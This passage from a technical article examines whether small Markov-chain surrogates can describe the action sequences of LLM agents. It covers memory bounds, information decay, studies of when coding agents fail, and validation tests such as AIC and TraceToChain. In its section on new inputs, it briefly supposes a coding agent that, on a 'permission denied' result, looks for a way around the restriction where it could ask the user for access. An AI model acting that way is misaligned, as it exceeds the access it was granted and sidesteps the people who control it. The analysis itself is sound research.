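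A short chain of states is enough to track a single budget. Tracking several budgets at once can take many more states, because independent counts multiply. Three tools with separate retry counts from 0 to 5 give 6³ = 216 combinations, and the surrogate needs a copy of its other states for each combination that can occur.

A surrogate needs N + 1 states to count up to N. Storing a count of up to 100 takes only 6.7 bits, but a diagram with 101 nearly identical nodes is not a useful summary. If the count has no upper limit, no finite number of states is enough. If the agent can handle items in any order but must not repeat one, the surrogate has to record which items are done. Each additional item then doubles the number of states, so ten files need 2¹⁰ states.

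**Copying.** An agent that follows its own plan has to reproduce an earlier sequence. With six kinds of action and five steps, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible plans, and each leads to a different continuation. A 25-state surrogate can't store even the first two steps, which have 36 possible combinations. It may still have learned that plans usually begin with a search and end with a test. Each step in its runs would then look reasonable, but the actions would often not match the plan from the same run. Keeping the plan in a file moves the memory outside the agent, but a surrogate of the whole loop still has to store it.

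### How dependence fades with distance

In most small Markov chains, dependence between distant steps disappears very quickly. Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prove that the mutual information between two labels τ steps apart eventually shrinks as

I(τ) ≈ C · |λ₂|^(2τ)

Here C is a constant and λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix with the second-largest absolute value. The closer |λ₂| is to 1, the more slowly the influence of the starting state fades.

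If an agent has two modes, exploring and fixing, and switches between them with probability 0.1 after each step, its λ₂ is 0.8. The mutual information between its modes at two different steps is 0.53 bits when the steps are adjacent, 0.008 bits when they are ten apart, and 0.0001 bits when they are twenty apart. It falls by a factor of more than 10¹⁷ from distance 10 to distance 100.

The same limit applies to HMMs. Two visible labels are linked only through the hidden states that emitted them, so they can't share more information than those hidden states do.

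Lin and Tegmark measured how much information symbols share at different distances in English and French text, a piece by Bach and a human chromosome. In all of them, the shared information falls roughly as a power law. Under a power law, multiplying the distance by ten always divides the shared information by the same factor, for example ten. Much more therefore remains at long range than in a typical Markov chain.

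They propose hierarchy as an explanation. If a text grows like a tree, with a theme dividing into parts and each part into smaller parts, two distant words can have a recent common ancestor. In a tree that splits in two at every level, words about 1,000 positions apart are typically only about 20 links apart. Dependence falls exponentially with the number of links, but the number of links grows only logarithmically with distance, so dependence falls as a power law with distance. Some probabilistic context-free grammars behave this way, but no finite-state HMM can maintain a power law over unlimited distances.

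#### When the exponential limit does not apply

The theorem assumes that the chain can get from every state to every other and that it has no fixed cycle. Without these conditions, dependence can level off instead of vanishing. If an agent chooses Python or Rust at the start and never changes, the chain has two separate components and keeps that choice for the whole run. The coding agent's four-step loop is a fixed cycle. If we start watching at a random point, a label shares 1.5 bits of information with the label 1,000 steps later, as much as with the label four steps later. However, neither case produces a power law.

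A chain can also lose information so slowly that the decay hardly matters within a run. If the two-mode agent switches with probability 0.005, modes 30 steps apart still share 0.44 bits of information. Several such modes with different lifetimes can together approximate a power-law decay over a limited range. For example, three independent two-state modes that last about 10, 100 and 1,000 steps need only eight combined states.

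Lin and Tegmark also consider imitating a power law by making the state a list of recent symbols, which requires more parameters. With 4 symbols and a memory of 1,000 steps, it takes about 10⁶⁰². They also compared models fitted to Wikipedia text. A Markov chain that used the last two characters had about 1,000 times as many parameters as an LSTM, but at distances above about five characters, its text had less than a fifth of the mutual information of the LSTM's text. At long distances, the LSTM's text had less mutual information than Wikipedia.

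#### Pairs of symbols can mislead

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) argue in *L²M* that the information shared by pairs of symbols is the wrong thing to measure. Their counterexample is a source that picks one word at random and repeats it forever. Any two words in its output share the maximum amount of information, however far apart they are, but a first-order chain describes the source exactly because each word depends only on the one before it.

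They instead measure how much information two adjacent blocks of text share. As the blocks get longer, this amount stays constant for the repeating source but grows as a power of the block length for natural text. The log₂(m) bound is fixed for a model with a fixed number of states, so the information shared in natural text eventually exceeds it.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended the measurement to blocks of tens of thousands of characters by using four open language models to estimate the probabilities. The exponent was 0.60 to 0.66 for historical books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) also found that more context improves prediction out to at least 10,000 characters in many English texts.

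Suppose a surrogate needs at least 25 states to model blocks of a certain length. With an exponent of 0.6, blocks twice as long share about 7.0 bits and need about 130 states, while blocks ten times as long share 18.5 bits and need about 370,000.

Chen and colleagues show that neural networks face the same limit. A transformer stores something for every earlier token (a word or part of a word), so its memory grows with the text. Mamba, an alternative design, has a fixed-size memory. On old books, a transformer and a Mamba model of about the same size predicted equally well near the start of a 4,096-token passage, but the transformer predicted later tokens better.

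These results are about text, and an agent's action labels may behave differently, as even computer code does. Lufkin and colleagues found that in code repositories, the benefit of doubling the context stays roughly flat up to about 1,000 characters and then declines. In formal mathematical proofs, it peaks at a few hundred characters, so a single power law fits neither code nor proofs.

### A language model is also a finite Markov chain

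Language models are themselves finite Markov chains, so a chain can describe them. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) treats every possible text that fits in the context window as a state. The model moves to the next state by adding a token and, if the window is full, dropping the oldest one. The next state depends only on the current one, so this is an exact first-order chain.

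As with any agent that has bounded memory, the difficulty is the number of states. With 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 4,000 tokens, there are about 100,000⁴⁰⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. The bound then lets the past and future share up to 66,000 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for 25 states. Zekri and colleagues estimate that the chain for GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, while the model's training data contained 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. They could write out the full transition table only for a toy model with two symbols and a context of three symbols, which has 14 states.

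Most of these texts are gibberish, so *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible contexts as T · b^(K−1), where T is the number of tokens, K is the context length and b is the typical number of plausible next tokens. Even if only two tokens were plausible at each point, a context of 4,000 would leave about 10¹²⁰⁹ states. Many of them probably lead to the same behaviour and could be merged, but knowing that the model is a finite chain doesn't help determine how many.

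The objection also seems to imply that language models must lose distant information exponentially fast, and in a formal sense they do. Zekri and colleagues prove that the prompt's influence eventually disappears if the model keeps generating text. Their guarantee depends on the probability of the least likely full window of text. For a model with 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible windows, that probability is at most 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the guarantee is uninformative for any run that could take place. At a normal level of randomness, even the 14-state toy model took about 300 steps to settle, and at a low level it had not settled after a million.

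A short Markov chain can still describe a language-model agent well, but only if the agent's action labels need far less memory than its text. Whether they do has to be established from evidence about the agent.

### Evidence from real agents

The largest set of annotated runs supports the view that early steps have late consequences. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, with seven language models and three agent frameworks. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, a language model drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed the whole run and settled three points in time:

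- the decisive error, which came at a median of step 7;
- the point after which the agent never recovered, at about step 12;
- the first visible sign of failure, at about step 16.

The median failed run had 27 steps. The differences between these medians do not show the typical gaps within a run. The medians for the decisive error and the point of no return are five steps apart, but the median time from one to the other was one step. The annotators knew how each run ended, which may have made some early mistakes look more decisive than they were. Early errors do not always make a run fail, since 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one.

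In one failed run, the agent tried to change into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong directory. The problem first became visible at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository.

A chain would have to look back 21 labels to connect these two steps, and with 24 labels that means about 10²⁹ possible contexts. A small state machine could still connect them, because it only has to track one bit, whether the agent is in the right directory. The surrogate could do this with two copies of each state, which would give it 50 states instead of 25.

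The labels also have to contain the bit. If the failed command gets the same label as a successful one, no amount of memory can recover the difference. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem when another language model monitored partial runs without knowing how they ended. Given only the name of the task, it flagged 18% of the runs that had already passed the point of no return. Adding the task's core requirements raised this to 29%. Some actions are errors only because of what the instructions require, so a surrogate may need the instructions as an input more than it needs extra states.

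Their data on recovery provide evidence of a different kind of dependency. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. If a surrogate had a single "recovering" state with fixed chances of success and failure at each step, the two medians would be equal, because the time until the agent leaves such a state doesn't depend on which way it leaves. The real agents seem less likely to recover the longer a repair lasts. Either the time already spent affects the chances of recovery, or the runs mix easy and hard errors that need separate states.

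Two other studies found similar delays. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median position of the original fault was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. In a 50-step run, that would mean a fault at step 9 and a symptom about 34 steps later. A language model made these annotations, one instance per run, so the exact figures are less reliable than those from the coding agents. *TrajAudit* (2026) tests an automated tool for finding the earliest decisive error in a coding agent's run. Of the tool's wrong answers, 81% were too late, by 14.5 steps on average, often because the tool picked the step where the damage became visible.

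None of these studies measures how many bits an agent's past and future labels share. The closest evidence is that the recurrent network predicted SWE-agent's labels much better than a first-order chain did. This suggests substantial memory in the labels, but it doesn't show how many states an exact surrogate would need.

### Richer models and what they cost the reader

A modeller can add a specific kind of memory instead of thousands of states. Each kind captures some of the dependencies but makes the diagram harder to read in a different way.

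| Model | What it restores | What it still misses | Cost in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Markov | Durations and fixed budgets | Nesting, copying, identifiers | A duration chart for every state |
| Hierarchical | Phases, reused routines, nesting to a fixed depth | Identifiers, unlimited nesting | Several linked diagrams |
| Stack | Nesting to any depth, one unlimited count | Copying in the original order | The state alone no longer describes the situation |
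| Registers and counters | Identifiers and counts | Plans longer than the number of registers | Conditions and assignments on the arrows |

A semi-Markov model gives each state its own distribution of how long the agent stays there. The retry state can then last exactly 5 steps, and in the most general version the next state can depend on the time spent, which would suit the recovery data. The state diagram keeps the same states and arrows. But 25 states with durations of up to 30 steps need up to 725 additional probabilities, and fitting a version with hidden states requires a modified Baum–Welch algorithm. For agents with retry limits or step limits, this option probably offers the most benefit of the four for the complexity it adds.

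Hierarchical models replace a repeated part of the diagram with a reference to a smaller machine. If four phases of a task each use the same six-state repair routine, a flat machine has 24 states for repairs, while a hierarchical one has the four phases and a single copy of the routine. A hierarchical model of fixed depth can always be expanded into a flat one, so it adds no new behaviour, but it is much easier to read. The main difficulty is finding where each phase begins and ends, because the labels rarely mark these boundaries.

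A stack handles unlimited nesting with very few rules. For the three kinds of job, the surrogate adds a marker when a job starts and removes the top marker when that job ends, so one control state replaces all 364 states. However, a reader learns almost nothing from the control state without also knowing what is on the stack. A stack returns items in reverse order, so it suits interrupted jobs but not plans that the agent carries out from first to last.

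A register stores a value, such as the booking number from the lookup. The arrow for "cancel" can then require the same number, which replaces a million states with one condition. The modeller has to put the values back into the labels and work out which of them matter. The surrogate remains fairly easy to analyse if it only checks whether two values are equal. Counters are riskier because a surrogate with two unbounded counters that it can test for zero can simulate any computer program, which makes it as hard to analyse as an agent with unbounded memory. A counter with a fixed maximum avoids this.

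A flat machine would need about 5 million states to describe an agent that reuses a 20-bit booking number and is allowed 5 retries. Adding one register and one counter might reduce the diagram to ten nodes, but the reader would then have to track the booking number and the retry count as well as the arrows to follow a run.

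## Testing the model against recorded runs

A surrogate with more states or extra memory is worth using only if it describes the agent better, and the easiest way to find out is to test it against recorded runs. Replay fitness doesn't measure how accurate the model's probabilities are, so other tests must check them. The first decision is how to split the runs, because a bad split makes every later test unreliable.

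### Splitting by task

The modeller fits the surrogate to some of the data and tests it on the rest. If the modeller assigns individual steps at random, neighbouring steps from the same run end up in both sets. A test step with seven labels of context shares most of that context with training steps, so a model can score well by memorising. Keeping each run in one set avoids this, but benchmarks often contain many runs of the same task, which can be nearly identical. The safest split therefore keeps all runs of a task in the same set.

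Cho and colleagues assigned runs to the training and test sets at random, although the four language models in their customer-service data attempted identical tasks. Even if each model ran each task only once, there would be a 99% chance that a test run's task also appeared in the training set. Their WebArena data is also very repetitive. Only about 4% of its 8,337 runs have a unique label sequence, compared with 82% on SWE-agent.

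Researchers who predict the next step in business processes have already encountered this problem. In *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) examined five standard collections of process records. They did not split any run between the training and test sets, and they also tried testing on the most recent 20% of runs. In every collection, more than 80% of the partial runs in the test set also appeared in the training set. A baseline that looks up the partial run and predicts its most common continuation did as well as a modern neural network on two collections and came within a few percentage points on the others. The researchers suggest that much of the field's apparent progress may be illusory.

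Such overlap helps some models more than others. A first-order chain has too few parameters to memorise whole runs, so its score hardly changes, while a model with a long context can gain a lot. Overlap therefore tends to exaggerate the benefit of extra memory. It is harmless if the surrogate only has to describe new runs of the same tasks, but supporting a claim about new tasks requires splitting the data by task.

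### Held-out cross-entropy and two baselines

A cross-entropy of 1.07 bits per step is hard to interpret on its own. It helps to compare it with a weak baseline, which predicts from label frequencies alone, and a strong one, such as a recurrent network trained on the same label sequences. The share of the known predictability that the surrogate captures is

share = (H_frequencies − H_surrogate) / (H_frequencies − H_strong)

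where each H is a cross-entropy on held-out runs. On SWE-agent, the three values are 2.850, 1.071 and 0.507 bits, so the last-action machine captures roughly 76%. If we use blind guessing as the weak baseline and the seven-label regression as the strong one, as Cho and colleagues do, the same machine captures 90%.

Accuracy shows a bigger difference. The table gives the share of held-out steps on which each model's most likely label was correct.

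| Dataset | Label frequencies | Last-action machine | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 49.1% | 65.7% | 85.0% |
| Customer service, telecom | 33.0% | 61.8% | 81.2% |
| Customer service, retail | 27.4% | 72.6% | 80.7% |
| Customer service, airline | 30.8% | 69.2% | 79.6% |

These figures include user messages, which make up half of the SWE-agent labels and are easy to predict. If both models predict all the user messages correctly, the machine correctly predicts only about 31% of the agent's own actions and the network about 70%.

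Accuracy and cross-entropy should also be consistent with each other. Cho and colleagues report 100% accuracy for their machine on SWE-smith, but a cross-entropy of 0.638 bits. A fitted chain whose best guess is always right over thousands of steps should have a cross-entropy close to zero, and the network reached only 86% accuracy on the same number of steps. The 100% is therefore probably an error.

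Abb and colleagues suggest another upper limit on accuracy, which needs no trained network. If a partial run occurs ten times in the test set and an edit follows seven times, no predictor that uses only the labels can be right more than seven times. Adding up these maximums across all partial runs gives the highest possible accuracy. The method works only if partial runs repeat. On SWE-agent, most long partial runs probably occur once, and each of those gets a limit of 100% even if the next step was unpredictable. For long, varied runs, it is better to compare against a strong sequence model, though a still better model might find more structure.

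Steps within a run depend on each other, so 20,000 test steps from 400 runs provide much less evidence than 20,000 independent steps would. A modeller can account for this by computing the difference between two models' scores on each task, then resampling whole tasks to get a confidence interval for the average difference.

### Comparing orders

The next question is whether longer memory would improve the chain. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) gives a quick answer:

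AIC = −2ℓ + 2p

Here ℓ is the natural logarithm of the probability the fitted chain assigns to the data, and p is the number of free parameters. The chain with the lower AIC is the better choice. With m labels, moving from first to second order adds m(m − 1)² parameters if every context can occur.

Extra parameters always improve the fit, even when they describe nothing real. If the first-order chain is correct, twice the gain in ℓ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, as *Alignment-Free Sequence Analysis and Applications* (2018) explains for DNA sequences, and averages about one per extra parameter. The AIC penalty is two per extra parameter, so a real dependency has to add more than about one per extra parameter to this doubled gain before the second-order chain usually has the lower AIC.

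SWE-agent has 24 labels, so the second-order chain has 12,696 more parameters than the first-order chain, which adds a penalty of 25,392. Each bit saved adds 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 to twice the log-likelihood, so the estimated saving of 0.26 bits per step adds about 40,000 over the collection's roughly 111,000 steps. The entropy estimates are rough, but the margin is large enough that the first-order chain very probably fails this test.

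The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with ln n, where n is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, ln n is about 6.9. The AIC's error rate doesn't go to zero as the data grows. When a two-label chain is truly first-order, for example, the AIC still selects second order over first about 13.5% of the time. The BIC's error rate does go to zero, but *Markov Chain Order estimation with Conditional Mutual Information* (2013) notes that the BIC does worse than the AIC on small samples.

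*Performance of Higher-Order Networks in Reconstructing Sequential Paths* (2024) points out that the AIC can also select a higher order simply because there are more observations. Anyone who reports that a first-order model is enough should therefore report the number of steps.

### Generating runs from the surrogate

A first-order chain is fitted to the frequencies of labels and adjacent pairs, so it reproduces them almost automatically, and agreement on them is weak evidence that the model is faithful. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) illustrates how two action sequences can have similar proportions of each action but come from different hidden processes. Success rates are also weak evidence, because agents with similar rates can follow different action sequences, as Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues point out in *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026).

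A better test compares real and generated runs on quantities that the modeller did not use to fit the surrogate, such as run length, number of loops and time to success. The modeller generates many sets of runs from the surrogate, each as large as the held-out set and with the same step limit. If the real runs average 55 steps and the generated sets average between 38 and 44, the surrogate produces runs that are too short, even if its cross-entropy is good.

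Counting loops over a whole run can reveal more than a score per step. Cho and colleagues found that SWE-agent's failed runs contain an average of 54.8 loops (returns to an earlier state), compared with 25.3 in successful runs. Yet the uncertainty about the next label, given the previous three, differs by less than 0.07 bits between the two groups.

Another test is whether the model reproduces the relationship between a run's length and how it ends. Cho and colleagues sorted the failed SWE-agent runs into two clusters. In one, with 44% of the runs, the agent gets stuck in an editing loop and the average run has 99 steps. In the other, the agent nearly always submits an answer and the average is 29. A first-order chain that keeps cycling through the same states would probably produce submitted runs about as long as its other runs, because its current state carries almost no information about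 how many steps have passed. Part of the observed difference may come from the clustering, which can group runs by features related to length. Comparing length by final action would avoid that problem.

### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* combines several of these ideas in a pipeline called TraceToChain, which fits an absorbing chain that ends in success or failure. The pipeline finds the chain's other states by Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups.

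The transition probabilities, estimated with add-one smoothing, go into a matrix Q for moves between ordinary states, and a vector R for moves from each ordinary state to success. If e is a row vector that marks the starting state, the probability of success within d steps is

P(success within d steps) = e (I − Q^d) N R, with N = (I − Q)⁻¹

The matrix N contains the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. Multiplying those visits by the chance of success at each one gives the probability of eventual success. The Q^d term removes successes that come after step d.

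Suppose a repair agent has two states, "edit" and "test", and starts in "edit". From there it makes another edit with probability 0.5, runs the tests with 0.4 and fails with 0.1. From "test" it returns to "edit" with probability 0.5, succeeds with 0.4 and fails with 0.1. Then

Q = [0.5 0.4; 0.5 0], R = [0; 0.4], N = [3.33 1.33; 1.67 1.67]

where a semicolon separates rows. An average run contains 3.33 visits to "edit" and 1.33 to "test", so the probability of eventual success is 1.33 × 0.4 = 53.3%. Following the probabilities forward gives the chance for each step limit.

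| Steps taken | In "edit" | In "test" | Succeeded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 25.3% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 10.1% | 36.4% |

The formula gives the same answer. The chance of eventual success is 53.3% from "edit" and 66.7% from "test", so the runs still going after five steps contribute 0.191 × 53.3% + 0.101 × 66.7% = 16.9 percentage points. Subtracting this from 53.3% leaves 36.4%. With a limit of ten steps, the chance of success is 49.0%.

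TraceToChain also gives 95% intervals for the transition probabilities, typically about 0.11 wide in the paper's examples. An interval of that width around the 0.4 chance of success after a test would run from 0.345 to 0.455. If the failure probability changes to compensate, the chance of eventual success ranges from 46% to 61%. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of runs, and assume that the states and the first-order chain are right.

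#### The two-part test

TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes two checks. The first is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on successful runs, which finds the largest gap between the real and predicted shares of these runs that have finished by each step. The chain passes if the p-value is above 0.05. The second requires the first-order chain to have a lower AIC than the second-order one.

The two checks catch different errors. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tried them on 15 artificial collections of runs in which the next state depended on the previous two. The test on success times rejected none of them, while the AIC comparison rejected all 15, by margins of 1,310 to 1,540. A second-order dependency changes which states follow each other but can leave the finishing times almost unchanged. The combined test accepted all 30 collections from a true first-order chain.

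The success-time check also leaves out failed runs. A chain that predicts a 70% success rate for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time can still pass if successful runs take about as long as it predicts. Comparing the full success curves, with failures included, would reveal the error.

The paper makes that comparison on artificial data modelled on seven agent frameworks. For each framework, it generates 400 runs from a known absorbing chain, adds noise to the features, fits TraceToChain to half of the runs, and tests it on the other half. The largest gap between the predicted and actual success curves was 5.3 percentage points, and all seven chains passed the success-time check.

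This shows that the pipeline can recover a Markov chain when one exists, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains. Another of the paper's checks is weaker still, since it only tests whether runs sampled from a given chain fit that same chain. The paper acknowledges both limits and leaves tests on raw runs from SWE-bench and τ-bench, two widely used agent benchmarks, to future work. The calculation for SWE-agent suggests that a first-order chain over Cho and colleagues' labels would fail the AIC half of the test.

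#### Why passing is not proof of fit

A p-value above 0.05 means the data didn't clearly contradict the chain, either because the chain is good or because there are too few runs. The success-time check compares the held-out successes with 8,000 runs sampled from the fitted chain. With 200 successes, it rejects the chain only if the largest gap between the two curves is more than about 10 percentage points. With 20 successes, the threshold is about 30 points, so collecting fewer runs makes a poor chain more likely to pass.

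The published p-values also look too high. If the chain were correct and the test well calibrated, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. All seven were 0.776 or higher, which would happen by chance about once in 35,000 tries. This is probably because success times are small whole numbers with many ties, and the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects too rarely on such data.

A test is more useful if it sets the largest acceptable error in advance and then reports how large the error could be. With 200 successful runs, there is 95% confidence that the true curve of success times is within about 10 percentage points of the observed one at every point. If the chain's curve differs from the observed one by up to 3 points, the true error could still be as large as 13. An error that large may be acceptable for a rough cost estimate but not for a safety limit.

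### An early choice that the order test misses

Even with hundreds of runs, a surrogate can pass these tests and still miss the most important decision in every run. Suppose an agent starts by planning either a fix or a report, with equal probability. At each later step, it submits what it planned with probability 0.02, which ends the run, and otherwise searches or reads at random. The average run has 51 steps.

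A first-order chain keeps no record of the plan once the agent searches or reads, so it samples the final action at random. In 49% of the runs it generates, the agent plans one action and submits the other, which the real agent never does. But the chain reproduces the label frequencies and run lengths. Its cross-entropy is 1.14 bits per step, close to the 1.12 of a perfect model. If a submitted fix counts as success, the success times match too.

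The order test also fails to detect the problem. Four labels can follow a search or a read, so each context has three free probabilities. The first-order chain has two contexts, search and read, so it has 6 parameters. The second-order chain also conditions on the label before the search or read, which gives it eight contexts and 24 parameters. The penalty for the 18 extra parameters is 36.

The second-order chain can use the plan only if the run ends after exactly one search or read. This happens in 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 2% of runs, or about 6 out of 300. In each of them, using the plan doubles the predicted probability of the correct ending, which adds 1.39 to twice the log-likelihood, for a total of about 8. Chance adds roughly 18, one for each extra parameter, and the resulting 26 is well below 36. In most collections of this size, the first-order chain would pass.

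The result would reverse with about 660 runs, but a second-order chain would barely help. It would still get the ending wrong in 48% of its runs, because nearly all runs contain more than one search or read.

Comparing the first and last actions exposes the problem. They share 1 bit of mutual information in the real runs, because the plan fully determines the ending, but less than 0.001 bits in the chain's runs. With 300 runs, chance alone would produce an estimate of about 0.002 bits, so the difference is far too large to be noise. One bit is within the log₂(m) bound for any surrogate with at least two states. Giving the surrogate two copies of its search and read states, one for each plan, removes the error.

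In practice, it is hard to know which two steps to compare. Obvious pairs include the first and last actions, the task type and the final action, and the first error and the outcome. To find the level expected from chance, the modeller can shuffle the final actions between runs and repeat the calculation. Trying many pairs will produce some false alarms, so the modeller should check any pair that looks important on runs that were not used to find it.

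### Pooling easy and hard tasks

A surrogate fitted to many tasks together can have the right average success rate and still be wrong about repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half of its tasks and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. If its attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is

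(0.95⁵ + 0.45⁵) / 2 = 40%

A single success rate of 70% implies that all five attempts at a task succeed 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time. The pooled surrogate underestimates how often this happens because it treats every task as equally uncertain. It also underestimates how often all five attempts fail, giving 0.24% when the true figure is 2.5%. The 17% would be correct if the five attempts were on five different tasks, each chosen at random.

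*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves in general that when attempts share something that affects their chance of success, such as task difficulty, the probability that all of them succeed is at least as high as the average success rate implies, and the probability that at least one succeeds is at most as high. The paper recommends treating the gap between the actual and implied probabilities as a warning sign. For two attempts, the gap equals the variance of the success rates between tasks. In the example, the probability that both attempts succeed is 0.5525 instead of 0.49, and the difference, 0.0625, is the square of each group's distance from the average, 0.25. Two runs per task are therefore enough to detect the problem, given enough tasks.

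Pooling can also make an agent appear to have memory that it lacks. Suppose an agent chooses between "edit" and "test" at random at every step, with a 90% chance of "edit" on some tasks and 10% on an equal number of others. On any one task, earlier steps have no effect on later ones. In the pooled data, however, the chance of another edit is 82% after one edit and 89% after two, because a second edit makes it more likely that the task is one of the 90% tasks. With enough data, a higher-order chain would have a better AIC than the first-order chain. It would also predict better, but it would misrepresent how the agent works. Repeating the order test separately for each type of task, before adding states, can show whether the memory comes from the agent or from mixing the tasks.

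## Testing the model on new inputs

Tests on recorded runs can't show how an agent behaves in situations that the runs don't contain. Suppose two coding agents are identical except that, when a tool returns "permission denied", one asks the user for access and the other looks for a way around the restriction. If that result never occurs in their recorded runs, the agents produce the same runs, and no test on those runs can tell them apart.

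The surrogate still makes a prediction for this situation. With add-one smoothing and 24 labels, it assigns every label a probability of 1/24 in a state that never occurred in the data. That number comes from the smoothing formula and contains no information about the agent.

New conditions can also make a known weakness matter more. Suppose a surrogate averages 1 bit of surprise per step in ordinary work and 6 bits when a tool has failed. If failures affect 1% of the recorded steps, the overall average is 1.05 bits. On a server where failures affect 30% of steps, the average rises to 2.5 bits, although neither the agent nor the surrogate has changed.

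### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar data

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* measured how well simplified networks match the originals on new inputs. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The transformers had to predict closing brackets whose opening bracket was at least ten positions back. They were almost always right on both familiar and new arrangements of opening and closing brackets, but their accuracy was about 75% when the nesting was deeper than in training.

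The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier positions the network uses, in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the attention vectors vary most.
- They grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They made the network use only the single position with the highest attention score.

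The simplified network used only four directions and made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. Their predictions often differed on new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly. Clustering produced a similar gap. The single-position version matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so anyone judging the original by this version would have overestimated its accuracy rather than underestimated it.

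The clustering result matters for state-based surrogates because several extraction methods also cluster hidden vectors to define states. Clusters reflect the largest differences in the data used to find them. For the bracket networks, the simplified vectors mostly captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar sequences but not for new ones. Including unfamiliar data when fitting the clusters might reduce the gap, but the simplification can still drop a feature that is essential on new inputs if that feature varies too little.

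The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer transformers they trained on Java and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on an exact earlier detail, such as a closing bracket or a repeated variable name. After they simplified one attention head that seems to copy earlier names, the network still matched the original's prediction for 75% of repeated names in Java, but for as few as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap. These networks are tiny, but the pattern suggests testing an agent's surrogate first on steps that reuse a file name, an identifier or an earlier plan.

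### Why next-step tests can miss a wrong state

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a board game in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to explain why a model can predict the next step well and still have the wrong states. In their version of Connect 4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has space, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

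Suppose a model ignores the board and picks a column at random. If the board has 1,000 rows and seven columns, no column is full on (1000/1001)⁷ = 99.3% of the possible boards, and every move on those boards is legal. The model therefore scores above 99% on next-move legality without tracking the board.

Longer continuations expose the problem. If a column has three free spaces on one board and four on another, dropping four discs in that column is legal only on the second board. Those four moves are a distinguishing sequence, and the two boards may allow exactly the same moves until the last of them. A random sequence of four moves has only a 1 in 2,401 chance of being this one, so choosing test sequences deliberately works better than picking them at random.

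Vafa and colleagues use two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem:

- **Compression.** Two histories lead to the same true state. The model should permit the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Two histories lead to different true states. The model should permit some continuations after one history and not after the other, and these should match the true differences.

Both tests use the shortest continuations that reveal a difference. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces. A model has to pass both tests, because the random column picker, which treats all histories alike, gets a perfect compression score but has zero distinction recall.

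### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan. Each state is a combination of current intersection and destination, and the true map's 4,580 intersections give about 21 million such combinations. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

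| Training routes | Legal next turns | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied lengths | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The position probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the current intersection from the network's internal activity. By the two older measures, all three transformers seem to have learned the map. But they often permitted different continuations after two histories that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination.

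To test whether this matters in practice, the researchers sometimes replaced the transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one, much as a road closure might force a detour. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

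The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance per turn produces a detour on roughly a third of routes. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour probably ruined most of the routes where it occurred. The transformer trained on random walks handled detours much better, even though it failed the compression test for half the states. Poor compression therefore doesn't always lead to failures, and three transformers are too few to show which score best predicts failures.

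The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk transformer's routes, and it contained streets with impossible directions. When they added random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the transformer's rare mistakes were not just random errors in following a correct map.

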